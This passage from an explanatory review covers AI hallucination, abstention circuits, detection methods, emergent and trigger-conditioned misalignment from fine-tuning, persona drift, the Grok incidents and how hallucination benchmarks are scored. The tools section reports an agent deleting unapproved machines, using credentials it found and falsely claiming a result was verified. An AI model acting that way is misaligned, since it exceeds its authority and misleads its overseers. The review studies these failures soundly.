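In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of a network that determine whether it answers or abstains. They studied ten models of 3 to 14 billion parameters from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama, Ministral and Phi families, using 1,000 questions from each of three data sets that mix answerable and unanswerable questions. Some of the unanswerable questions have no definitive answer, and others come with a text that lacks the necessary information.

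Nguyen and colleagues compared the scores that each model gave to possible openings of its reply before it wrote anything. They took the highest score among openings that start an answer and subtracted the highest score among openings that start an abstention, such as "I don't know". They predicted an answer when this margin was zero or more and an abstention when it was negative. These predictions were correct 97.6% of the time.

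The margin tended to be lower for unanswerable questions in all 30 combinations of model and data set. Nguyen and colleagues measured the separation by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen answerable question gets a higher margin than a randomly chosen unanswerable one. The average was 0.811, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The models therefore carried information about which questions they could not answer, but they still favoured answering between 11% and 41% of the unanswerable questions, depending on the model.

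Nguyen and colleagues then looked for the components that produced the margin. Each layer of the models has attention heads, which move information between words, and a sublayer that processes the information further. The outputs of all these components add up, so each one's contribution to the margin can be calculated. The researchers put an adjustable gate on every component and trained the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. They then continued the training twice, once with added pressure to open every gate and once with pressure to close every gate. Most gates moved in the direction of the pressure. The few that did not identified the components that mattered, a median of 5.2% of the total.

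Nguyen and colleagues sorted these components into those that promote answering and those that promote abstaining. The components that promote answering were concentrated in earlier layers. By 60–70% of the way through the network, more than twice as many of them had appeared as components that promote abstaining. Support for answering built up over the first 80% of the layers even when the model finally abstained. The push towards abstaining came late and was often too weak to reverse the decision to answer.

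Amplifying the components supported this account. Making those that promote abstaining up to three times stronger reduced the share of unanswerable questions that the models answered from 29.6% to 19.7%, but raised the share of answerable questions that they declined from 32.0% to 41.5%. Strengthening the components that promote answering had the reverse effect, and when these were ten times their normal strength, the models declined almost no answerable questions. However, the models still answered some unanswerable questions even when the components that promote abstaining were 1,000 times stronger.

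The results of removing components are harder to interpret. Removing the components that promote abstaining made the models switch to answering more often than to abstaining, as expected. But removing the components that promote answering also made them answer more. The rate of switching from abstaining to answering was 31.7%, compared with 3.4% from answering to abstaining. The average AUROC fell by 0.17, compared with 0.069 when Nguyen and colleagues removed the same number of components at random. They conclude that the components for answering also encode whether a question is answerable, so "promotes answering" only roughly describes what they do.

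### A direction for abstaining

Itai and colleagues studied the model's overall activity instead of its individual components. They wrote pairs of questions that differ in one detail. "Who wrote the novel Pride and Prejudice?" has an answer the model could have learned, while "Who wrote the novel Starlight Reverie?" asks about a book that does not exist. They averaged the model's internal activity over 64 questions of each kind and subtracted one average from the other. The difference is a direction in the space of possible activity, which they could add to or subtract from the model's activity as it processed a new question. They did the same for ambiguous questions and for harmful requests.

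The experiments mainly used Qwen3-4B and tested each direction on 128 further pairs. Adding a direction in the network's middle layers made the model abstain more on ambiguous questions and on questions about invented things. Adding one also made the model decline more questions it should have answered. Subtracting a direction made it abstain less, and random directions had no effect. The model already refused every harmful request in the test, so its refusal rate on those requests could not rise.

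The three directions overlap slightly. On a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical, the directions for missing knowledge and harmful requests had a similarity of 0.19. This small overlap was enough to affect the model's answers. The model at first expressed uncertainty when asked who played Susie Trenton in the film *When We First Met*, which has no such character. After Itai and colleagues subtracted the direction for harmful requests, it named an actress who does not exist. A developer who weakens refusals because users find a model too cautious could thus increase hallucinations. Reducing needless "I don't know" answers might likewise weaken the refusal of harmful requests.

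Both studies found that a small part of a network's activity causally affects whether the model abstains, and that pushing a model to abstain more also makes it give fewer good answers. They seem to disagree about where this happens, because Itai and colleagues' interventions had the most effect around the middle of the network, whereas Nguyen and colleagues found the components for abstaining mostly near the end. The results are compatible if later components act on a signal already present in the middle layers, but neither study tested this.

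The findings of Nguyen and colleagues conflict more seriously with the account of Lindsey and colleagues, in which the model declines by default and answers when it recognises an entity. Nguyen and colleagues describe nearly the opposite, a lean towards answering that late signals work against. The early components do not seem to be the known-entity features under another name, because removing those features should make a model decline more often, and removing the early components made it answer more. Different models or kinds of question may explain the conflict. An unfamiliar name and a passage with a missing sentence are both reasons to abstain, but a network may handle them differently.

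How far these findings extend is uncertain. Itai and colleagues tested only two small models and drew their test questions from the same source as the pairs that defined the directions. Nguyen and colleagues obtained similar gains with their method on two models of 27 and 35 billion parameters, but they studied only unanswerable questions, not wrong answers to answerable ones.

### Flagging hallucinations in a live product

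A company that cannot train a model to abstain reliably might still detect hallucinations as they happen. One method is to ask the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. Semantic entropy measures their disagreement. The software samples several answers and groups those that mean the same thing, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one. It then calculates

H = −Σ p log p

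where p is the share of answers in each group and the sum runs over all groups. If every answer agrees, H is zero. DeepSeek-V3's three different dates for Adam Kalai's birthday form three groups of one, which gives H = log 3, or about 1.1, the highest possible value for three answers.

Disagreement between a model's answers is only a proxy for error. As *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) notes, semantic entropy detects only confabulations, a subset of hallucinations. If a model gives the same wrong answer every time, the method does not detect the error. In the comparison by Nguyen and colleagues, semantic entropy separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUROC of about 0.53 across the ten models, barely better than chance. The method was designed for a different task, detecting confabulations, but a live product would also receive unanswerable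 questions.

Kalai and colleagues tested a simpler version of the same idea, a two-answer safeguard. The error rates here, rounded to whole percentages of all questions, are calculated from their accuracy and net scores.

| Model | Correct, without the check | Correct, with it | Wrong, without the check | Wrong, with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
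| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

The check removed about two-thirds of the errors of three models and one-third of Claude's, but it also removed between 8% and 27% of the models' correct answers. SimpleQA consists of hard questions with short answers, so this trade-off would differ in a product whose users mostly ask easy ones.

Repeated sampling also takes more time and money. The two-answer check requires two complete answers and another call to compare them. *PARALLAX* (2026), a study of detection methods, used ten samples per question to calculate semantic entropy. A user would have to wait for all the samples before seeing a checked reply.

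Reading the model's internal activity takes much less computation. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict from this activity whether the model is hallucinating. *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations* (2026) reports that probes took between 1.3 and 6.7 milliseconds, whereas generating the answer took 4.33 seconds. The delay is therefore negligible, and a probe can flag a likely hallucination before the text reaches the user. Some probes learn to predict semantic entropy, which avoids the repeated sampling, but according to *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) they are less accurate than the full calculation. Probes also need access to the model's internals. The developer and anyone running a model with downloadable weights have this access, but a deployer that rents a closed model usually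 does not.

A hallucination detector's high scores can be misleading. "PARALLAX" gives the example of MedHallu, a medical benchmark whose test answers GPT-4 wrote while it could see the reference answer. One kind of detector picked up similarity to the reference text instead of a sign of hallucination, and this detection method does not carry over to answers a model generates live.

Nguyen and colleagues trained a small network on the activity of their circuit to decide when a model should abstain. It was right 81.4% of the time, 12.2 percentage points more often than the models' own margins. Most of the gain came from declining fewer answerable questions. The share of these declined fell from 32.0% to 12.7%, while the reported averages imply that the share of unanswerable questions answered fell only from 29.6% to about 25%. On two unfamiliar data sets, the average improvement was only 6.9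 points.

These rates look less favourable when unanswerable questions are rare. If a product receives 1,000 questions, 50 of them unanswerable, and the same rates apply, the detector would correctly stop about 38 answers and wrongly withhold about 121 good ones. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does, which would differ between a medical service and a trivia game.

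A cheaper option for a deployer without access to the model's internals is to tell the model to abstain when the evidence is insufficient. Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, compared such an instruction with an automatic gate that blocked answers if they varied between samples, changed when the question was reworded or overlapped little with the supplied text. Any answer to a question on which the model should have abstained counted as a hallucination. On 50 questions, the instruction cut GPT-4o's hallucinations from 30% to zero, but it also made the model decline one of the ten answerable questions. The gate blocked no answers to those ten, but with the gate GPT-4o still hallucinated on 18% of the 50. When two supplied sources contradicted each other, the gate let through seven of ten unsupported answers, because the model had picked one source and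 repeated it consistently.

The instruction was less reliable on a weaker model. In another test of 100 questions with no supporting text, GPT-3.5-turbo followed it only 62 times, whereas the gate blocked all 100 answers. But the test counted every answer as a hallucination, even a true one, so it does not show how many good answers the gate would block. Both tests were small, and all three models were old OpenAI models.

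Some errors are hard for either kind of detector to catch. Hu and colleagues asked models everyday questions in which an obvious cue points to the wrong answer, such as whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Many models recommend walking, even though the car has to be there to be washed. On 500 questions of this type, the error rate ranged from 3.6% for a Gemini model to 36.4% for a DeepSeek model. The questions contain no unknown entity, and a model that follows the same misleading cue each time will answer consistently.

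## How behaviour drifts from what was intended

Off-target behaviour can arise during training, develop over a long conversation, come from the text the model is given, or appear only when the model uses tools. Some of its causes are therefore outside the model.

### When a reward favours the wrong thing

A reward signal only approximates what a developer wants. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces one unintended behaviour to such a signal. ChatGPT used to offer a "Nerdy" personality, and OpenAI trained its models with a reward for that personality's playful style. The reward also unintentionally favoured metaphors about goblins, gremlins and other creatures.

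OpenAI first noticed ChatGPT's growing use of "goblin" after launching GPT-5.1 in November 2025. Users had complained that the model was overfamiliar, and a check of its verbal tics found that use of the word had risen by 175%. OpenAI found the cause only months later, with GPT-5.4. The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its uses of "goblin", about 78 times the rate in other responses. OpenAI then compared answers to the same training tasks with and without creature words. In 76.2% of the data sets, the reward for the Nerdy personality tended to score the answers with creature words higher.

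OpenAI had applied this reward only alongside the Nerdy system prompt, yet mentions of goblins rose by nearly the same proportion without that prompt. The company suspects a feedback loop, in which developers reuse a model's answers as examples for later training and so spread a rewarded habit to other settings. OpenAI began training GPT-5.5 before it had found the cause. That model mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did, although it never had the Nerdy personality, and OpenAI had to add an instruction against mentioning them to its coding tool, Codex. Flattery, which led OpenAI to withdraw an update to GPT-4o in April 2025, can do harm and is harder to measure than mentions of a harmless word.

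### Narrow training with broad effects

Businesses often fine-tune a finished model, which means training it further on examples of one task. They expect the model to improve at that task and otherwise stay the same. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) showed in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* that fine-tuning can also make a model behave badly outside the task. In experiments first reported in February 2025, they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that contained a security hole and no warning about it. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also started giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, such as telling a user who was fed up with their husband to consider hiring a hitman.

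A language model judged 20% of the answers to eight selected questions to be misaligned, meaning harmful or malicious, compared with none for the original GPT-4o. For the newer GPT-4.1, the rate was about 50%. However, the selection of questions makes the effect look larger. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the researchers chose the eight questions because their answers were interesting, and that the rate was only 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance.

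Betley and colleagues called the effect emergent misalignment. Their control experiments suggest that training on insecure code is not enough to cause it, because models trained on the same code did not become broadly misaligned when the user in the examples had asked for the flaws, for instance to teach a class. The researchers therefore think the intent implied by the examples matters. An assistant that slips flaws into a user's code unasked is acting like someone who wishes the user harm. The misaligned models still tended to refuse openly harmful requests, so a safety test that only counted refusals could miss the change.

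Other kinds of bad training have the same effect. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on incorrect advice in fields such as health, law and car maintenance. A model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money. Subtly wrong advice, which is harder to spot when checking training data by eye, caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice. Wang and colleagues found the same effect when they rewarded o3-mini, a reasoning model, for wrong answers. They suspect that such training draws on something the model already contains, because a single score per answer carries much less information than a written example.

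### Villains from the training text

Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to compare GPT-4o's internal activity before and after fine-tuning. They picked out 1,000 of its 2.1 million features, mainly those whose activity had increased most, and tried steering the model with each. The ten features with the strongest control over misalignment included one they named the "toxic persona", which was active in every misaligned model they examined. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and suppressing it made the fine-tuned models behave better. Some of the o3-mini models mentioned a "bad boy" persona in their written reasoning.

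One explanation of emergent misalignment is that pretraining teaches a model to imitate many characters, including villains, and fine-tuning on harmful answers makes a villain's answers more likely on every subject. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) searched one million web documents for the origin of these persona features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. Steering individual features produced misalignment rates of up to 62% in models that had been well behaved.

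*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports a more direct test. Removing a small set of persona directions from a model's activity throughout fine-tuning reduced misalignment from 27.7% to zero. Adding the same directions to a model that had not been fine-tuned raised misalignment to as much as 45.4%. This is good evidence that the directions help cause the behaviour. However, *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) found that some other proposed internal signs of misalignment did not consistently accompany misaligned behaviour during training.

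### How widespread the effect is

Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 open models, with up to 671 billion parameters, on secure and on insecure code. They had the two versions of each model complete 240 neutral sentence openings. Only two models, both above 200 billion parameters, had an insecure version that was significantly worse than the secure one in both training runs.

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, tested a wider range of bad lessons. They fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 data sets and measured eight behaviours separately, including hallucination and deception, on subjects outside the training data. They expressed each change as a share of the room the model had left to get worse:

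Δ = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

If a model hallucinated in 20% of its test answers before fine-tuning and 60% afterwards, Δ would be 0.4/0.8 = 0.5.

Averaged over data sets and behaviours, Δ ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B. Ministral's Δ for hallucination alone was 0.730, so fine-tuning on bad data can make a model much less truthful about unrelated subjects. Part of that rise may reflect lost ability, since its scores on general tests also fell by almost seven points.

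The two newest models changed least, but this is only partly reassuring. Gemma-4-31B averaged only 0.079 but still scored 0.425 on deception. Qwen3.8's near-zero result may be due to the fine-tuning method, which trains small additions to a network and left much of this model's unusual architecture untouched.

Schreiber and Goldstein found more misalignment in larger models, while Domingues and colleagues found no clear pattern. The choice of data partly explains this apparent disagreement. Domingues and colleagues tested models no larger than 70 billion parameters, and most of the misalignment they found came from data sets other than insecure code. Insecure code produced almost no misaligned answers on the eight standard questions, but it did make the models more discriminatory, which those questions did not detect.

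In most of these experiments, researchers deliberately wrote bad training data. When Wang and colleagues used natural human-written data instead, broad misalignment appeared only if the fine-tuned model had also become slightly incoherent or the original was already slightly misaligned. For a firm that fine-tunes a model on its own customer emails, the risk is probably much lower than the headline rates.

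### Repairs that can hide the problem

A developer could stop fine-tuning before misalignment appears. Schreiber and Goldstein saved their models at regular intervals and found that this would have worked in five of the seven runs that produced misalignment, while losing no more than 10% of the new skill. Betley and colleagues had doubted that early stopping would help, because in the model they followed, coding skill kept improving after misalignment had begun. Schreiber and Goldstein's evidence, which covers more models, favours early stopping. But one of their early-stopped models, Qwen3-235B, behaved much like the fully trained version when they gave it adversarial prompts.

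Retraining looks even easier, since Wang and colleagues fully suppressed the misalignment caused by training on insecure code with about 200 harmless examples. Rao and colleagues are more sceptical because most of the apparent rapid recovery in their experiments disappeared once they controlled for response length.

In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found a more serious flaw in such repairs. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but when the prompt described the user as bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned.

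Training on insecure code had a similar effect. When Dubiński and colleagues trained models on insecure code mixed with ordinary chat, the rate of misaligned answers stayed below 0.4%, even when insecure code made up 90% of the mixture. A system prompt asking for answers formatted as Python text raised the rate to 25.0%. Code-like cues still triggered misaligned answers after further training on 10,000 harmless examples.

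Inoculation prompting presents the bad behaviour as acceptable in the training prompt so that the model does not learn to be malicious in general. In tests, prompts that resembled the inoculation text became triggers for misalignment, even when their meaning was the opposite. This and the other repairs tested did reduce misalignment overall, so they are worth using, but a clean result on standard questions can give false confidence. Conditional misalignment is likely when harmless examples outnumber bad ones, as they usually do in real training data.

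### Long conversations

A model's character can also change during a conversation, without further training. Microsoft discovered this in February 2023, within days of opening a preview of its Bing chatbot. In a two-hour conversation, the chatbot told the *New York Times* journalist Kevin Roose that it loved him and he should leave his wife. Microsoft said that in sessions of 15 or more questions, Bing could become repetitive or be provoked into a tone the company had not designed. On 17 February it limited users to five exchanges per session and 50 per day, then raised the limits slightly a few days later. The cap was crude, but Microsoft could impose it immediately, before it knew the cause.

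Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, later studied what happens inside a model during such conversations. They had three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, each play 275 roles, such as consultant, jester and ghost. For each role, they combined five system prompts with 240 questions to get 1,200 answers. They discarded answers in which the model had not taken on the role and averaged the model's internal activity over the rest. They did the same for the model's ordinary assistant character.

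The Assistant Axis is the average activity for the assistant minus the average for the other roles. A model's position along this direction shows how close it is to its usual character. As a check, Lu and colleagues calculated the main direction in which the roles differed, without singling out the assistant, and found that it pointed roughly the same way. The axis also has some meaning before post-training, since pushing a pretrained model towards the assistant end made it describe itself more often as a therapist, a consultant or another kind of helpful person.

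Lu and colleagues tested three language models by having another model play the user in 100 conversations per subject, each up to 15 turns long. The tested models stayed close to their assistant character when the subject was coding or writing, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. All three showed this pattern, whichever of three language models played the user.

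A model can leave the assistant character without causing harm, since one playing an angel is about as far from that character as one playing a demon. But in a separate test, models further from the assistant character were more likely to answer the next harmful question, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. In one of the longer conversations, a simulated user came to believe that they were uncovering a conscious AI and mentioned that their family was worried. Qwen assured the user that they were not losing touch with reality. In another, Llama encouraged a distressed simulated user to leave the world behind.

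The content of the latest user message explained 53–77% of the variation in the model's position, and the model's previous position mattered less. The measurements therefore only partly support the gradual, turn-by-turn change that the term "persona drift" suggests. On this evidence, a session limit like Microsoft's would help mainly by giving a conversation less time to escalate, and would do little about a first message that is already distressing.

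The remedy that Lu and colleagues propose is activation capping, which sets a minimum position on the axis:

new activity = h − v × min(h·v − τ, 0)

Here h is the activity in one layer, v is the axis scaled to length 1, and τ is the minimum position allowed on that axis. The dot product h·v gives the model's current position. If τ is 5 and the position is 3, the formula adds 2v to h, which raises the position to 5. If the position is 7, the formula changes nothing.

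Capping activations in 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80 reduced harmful responses by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on four tests of ability. That figure comes from 1,100 prompts that told the model to play a harmful character, so it does not measure natural drift. To test natural drift, the researchers replayed only a few conversations with the same user messages, and the capped models responded more safely. They did not test real users, frontier models or models that reason before answering. Like the probes that flag hallucinations, capping requires access to the model's internals.

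Conversations between models drift too. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, ran 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics. They converted each reply into a list of numbers representing its meaning and tracked how these changed. When a model debated a copy of itself, the numbers settled into a region typical of that model, whatever the topic, which they call an attractor. The same thing happened when they gave the two copies neutral roles instead of opposing sides.

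When two different models debated, their final replies were on average 23.6% closer together than when each had debated itself. GPT-4.1 nano moved about two-thirds of the way towards its partners' usual end points, while Claude Haiku moved only about a quarter of the way. Claude Haiku's partners also picked up its habit of commenting on the conversation. The experiment suggests that a company combining several agents cannot predict their joint behaviour by testing each one separately. However, a change of style in a debate is not a harm, and the experiment provides little evidence about chats with people.

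### Instructions and retrieved text

A deployed model's behaviour can change while its weights stay the same, because its input includes the system prompt, other people's posts and search results as well as the user's message. On 8 July 2025 Grok, the chatbot that xAI runs on the social network X, praised Hitler and at one point called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports xAI's explanation that an update to code upstream of the bot had restored a set of old instructions the night before. The update was live for 16 hours before the company disabled the bot.

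xAI ran experiments on the instructions to find the lines responsible. One told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. Others told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and be engaging. According to xAI, these lines made Grok put engagement ahead of its core values and reinforce hate speech already present in a thread. The company removed the old code and published the new system prompt.

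The historian Angus Johnston called this explanation easily falsified. He wrote that in one of the most widely shared examples, Grok introduced the antisemitism itself, in a thread with no earlier bigoted posts, and persisted when users objected. Engadget also noted that some of the Nazi references were unprompted. These cases are evidence against the claim that Grok merely echoed extremists, and against Elon Musk's comment that it had been too compliant with users. The old instructions could still have been the trigger, but the lines that xAI quoted mention neither Jews nor Nazis, so the content must have come from other text in Grok's input or from the model itself.

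Grok 4, a new version of the underlying model, had a separate problem the same month. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, quotes xAI's explanation. The model has no surname, so when users asked for one, it searched the web and found the "MechaHitler" meme. When users asked what it thought about a topic, it reasoned that an AI has no opinions and searched for what Musk or xAI had said, to match its answer to theirs.

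The surname failure drew on material from an earlier failure. xAI responded by adding instructions to the system prompt for Grok 4 to base its answers on independent analysis and not to trust outside sources about its own identity. This kind of fix is quick to make, but it only covers questions that somebody has already noticed.

### Tools and permissions

An agent is a model that can act, for example by running commands or editing files, so its mistakes can do damage before anyone reads its answer. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6, the safety report published with the model in June 2026, found that the model went beyond the user's intent in coding tasks more often than GPT-5.5 did, though still rarely.

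eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* recounts one of the internal cases. A user had approved the removal of three named virtual machines, which are computers simulated in software. The agent could not find them, so it chose three others without asking, stopped their active processes and force-deleted the workspaces. Unsaved work may have been lost. Hyrax (2026) lists two more cases from the system card. In one, the model found login credentials in a hidden folder and used them without permission. In the other, it wrote in a research document that a calculation "had been computed and verified" when no such result existed.

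The system card, as Hyrax quotes it, attributes the behaviour to "overeagerness to complete the task" and a tendency to treat anything not clearly prohibited as allowed. This is more a description than an explanation. A likely explanation is that developers reward persistence. Suppose an agent in training scores 1 for a finished task and 0 for an unfinished one. If it meets an obstacle, stopping to ask for permission scores 0, while trying a workaround with a 30% chance of success scores 0.3 on average. The reward therefore favours the workaround, just as accuracy scoring favours a guess over "I don't know".

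Persistence is usually what the user wants, since a useful agent tries another route when the first one fails. But a grader that checks only the finished result cannot tell a permitted route from a forbidden one. The developer can add a penalty k for overstepping, which the grader detects with probability d. If the workaround succeeds with probability p, its expected score becomes

p − d × k

If p = 0.3 and the grader notices one overstep in ten, stopping scores better only if the penalty exceeds 3. False reports can arise in the same way. If the grader reads only the agent's summary, a false claim to have checked something scores as well as a true one and takes less effort.

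This argument shows that such rewards could produce the behaviour, not that they did so in GPT-5.6. Whatever the cause, developers can reduce the behaviour. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra was significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take potentially destructive actions, such as unauthorised transactions. But the company held back GPT-6.1 Astra partly because it had trouble staying within authorised tasks.

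### What a test of the model alone would miss

Testing a bare model with single questions can reveal training effects that appear whatever the topic, such as the malicious answers from the insecure-code models. It would miss the fish-recipe model's problem unless a question mentioned the sea. It would also miss one agent's influence on another and persona drift that takes ten turns to develop.

Scope failures depend on what the agent can access. A model without tools cannot delete virtual machines or search for credentials, so the tester has to give the agent realistic permissions and then check what it did as well as what it reported.

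The Grok incidents would have been even harder to catch. xAI attributed them to the restored instructions and the posts on X, which a test of the model alone would not have included. No test before 8 July 2025 could have shown Grok 4 giving "MechaHitler" as its surname, because the meme did not yet exist.

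## What tests before release can and cannot show

To measure hallucination before release, a tester needs questions with known answers, a way to grade the replies, and a rule for counting questions the model declines to answer. Changing any of these can change which model scores best.

### How a hallucination test is built

AA-Omniscience (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a test from the independent firm Artificial Analysis, measures what a model can recall without documents or web search. A software agent wrote its 6,000 questions from authoritative sources on 42 topics, including law, health and software engineering. The agent then revised questions that had more than one right answer. For example, it narrowed "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" to ask about a Privy Council case decided in 2020. The agent also dropped questions about the sources themselves,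 such as the date of the last change to the Python 3.13 documentation.

The firm also tried every question on models from many laboratories and used the results to keep the set difficult. The difficulty makes it easier to tell the leading models apart, but a model will usually make more errors on the test than on ordinary questions as a result.

The prompt tells the model to answer only if it is confident, because abstaining is better than being wrong. A second language model then grades the reply. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place. The grader marks "24.8" as correct, "25" as partially correct, "28.0" as incorrect, and an admission of uncertainty as not attempted. Jackson and colleagues chose Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash as the grader because its marks agreed with human marks more closely than those of three other models. Müller and colleagues point out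 that testers must calibrate such a grader against human judgement before they can trust it.

If c is the number of correct answers, p the number of partially correct ones, i the number of incorrect ones and a the number of abstentions, then

accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

net score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model did not answer correctly. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right, 2 partly right and 10 wrong, and abstains on 28. Its hallucination rate is 10/40, or 25%, although it gave a wrong answer to only 10% of the questions.

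The net score runs from −100 to 100. A model that always abstained would have scored 0 and ranked fourth among the 36 models in the 2025 paper. The model that abstained most still attempted 42% of the questions.

The current version of the test, v1.1, dates from October 2026. It has 3,000 questions, and each model answers them once, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The firm removed questions that had become too easy. It publishes some of the questions and keeps the rest private, which lets it check whether developers have trained their models on the public ones. There is little sign that they have. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* reports that, across 86 models, net scores on the public and private questions differed by an average of only 0.2 points.

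### Why accuracy and hallucination rate rank models differently

In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026), Artificial Analysis reported a hallucination rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. The firm's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) reported a rate of 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Both models ran at maximum effort, meaning they were set to spend the most computation on reasoning. Two Google models had lower rates at high effort, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

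A model's accuracy follows from its net score and hallucination rate. Wrong answers make up the hallucination rate times the share of questions not answered correctly, so

accuracy = (net score/100 + hallucination rate) / (1 + hallucination rate)

Claude Opus 5.5 had a net score of 48, which gives (0.48 + 0.50)/1.50, or 65%. Gemini 4 Carbon had a net score of 54, which gives (0.54 + 0.11)/1.11, or 59%. The rest of the table follows from these figures, rounded to whole numbers.

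| Share of all questions | Claude Opus 5.5 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 65% | 59% |
| Wrong | 17% | 5% |
| Partly correct or not attempted | 17% | 37% |
| Hallucination rate | 50% | 11% |
| Net score | 48 | 54 |

Claude gives more right answers than the other model, but also nearly four times as many wrong ones. Which model is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses k points, Claude scores higher only when k is below about 0.53, which might suit a trivia app but would not suit a pharmacy.

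Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, but it isn't among the three models with the highest net scores. Its net score is therefore at most 46, and its accuracy must be below 50%. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) called Carbon the frontier model least likely to hallucinate. Carbon had the best net score, but Argon had a lower hallucination rate. The error matters commercially because Tom's Hardware also expects a low hallucination score to be a selling point.

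Wide knowledge can partly offset a high hallucination rate. A model with GPT-6.2 Astra's hallucination rate of 59% would have to answer 71% of the questions correctly to match Carbon's net score. Claude Fable 5.1, the most accurate model in the October results, answered 68% correctly.

A model with a higher hallucination rate can give fewer wrong answers. Gemini 3 Pro answered 53% of the original questions correctly in November 2025 and had a hallucination rate of 88%, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. GPT-5, at high effort, answered 39% correctly and had a rate of 81%. Gemini therefore gave a wrong answer to about 41% of all questions, and GPT-5 to about 49%. A model can also have a low rate and know very little. An earlier ranking on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page placed MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, first for low hallucination rate.

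Rates from different versions of the test are not comparable. Engadget's *Google's first Gemini 4 model is 'Argon'* gave Argon's rate as 15% on the earlier version, against 4% on v1.1. For the same reason, the rates of 51% for GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort in September and 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra in November do not show that OpenAI's models got worse.

Comparisons within one version are more informative. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra had a hallucination rate of 51%, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, with no loss of accuracy. In the firm's overall Intelligence Index, accuracy on AA-Omniscience has a weight of 10% and avoiding hallucinations has a weight of 5%. Developers therefore get some reward when their models abstain, which most leaderboards do not offer.

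### When abstaining helps

An answer to a short factual question can rarely be partly wrong. Robertson, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *KGHaluBench*, tested 25 models on longer answers. Their software picks a random subject from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and prompts the model for an overview of about 200 words that includes three particular details. For the actor Robin Williams, these might be his occupation, place of birth and children. An automatic check sorts the replies into abstentions, replies that describe the right subject and replies that do not. A second check then looks for the three details in the replies that describe the right subject.

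Among models that recognised a similar share of the subjects, those that abstained more hallucinated less. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B both described the right subject in 38.8% of their replies. Llama abstained on 31.2% of the questions and hallucinated on 30.0%, while Gemma abstained on 2.5% and hallucinated on 58.7%. The two models had about the same breadth of knowledge and differed almost entirely in how often they abstained on subjects outside it.

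Other models abstained even more often. GPT-oss-20B declined 55.9% of the questions, GPT-5-mini 49.7% and Claude Sonnet 4 49.4%. Robertson and colleagues think such models would be more useful if they practised "constructive abstention", which means telling the user where to find reliable information.

Their results also show that a model can abstain often and still be wrong often when it answers. When GPT-oss-20B answered, it described the wrong thing 49.6% of the time, compared with 7.7% for GPT-5-mini. Both models declined about half the questions, but only GPT-5-mini seems to have been good at choosing which ones to decline. GPT-4.1 almost never abstained, yet its error rate was a comparable 10.8%, so broad knowledge can partly substitute for caution.

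The checks for the three details count a detail that the model leaves out as hallucinated, so they are stricter than the usual meaning of "hallucination". The automatic checks agreed with human judgement 79% of the time on whether a reply described the right subject and 88% of the time on individual facts, so small differences between models may come from the grading. All 25 models date from 2025 or earlier, so the pattern in the results is more useful now than the ranking of the models.

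### Documents, real traffic and unfinished work

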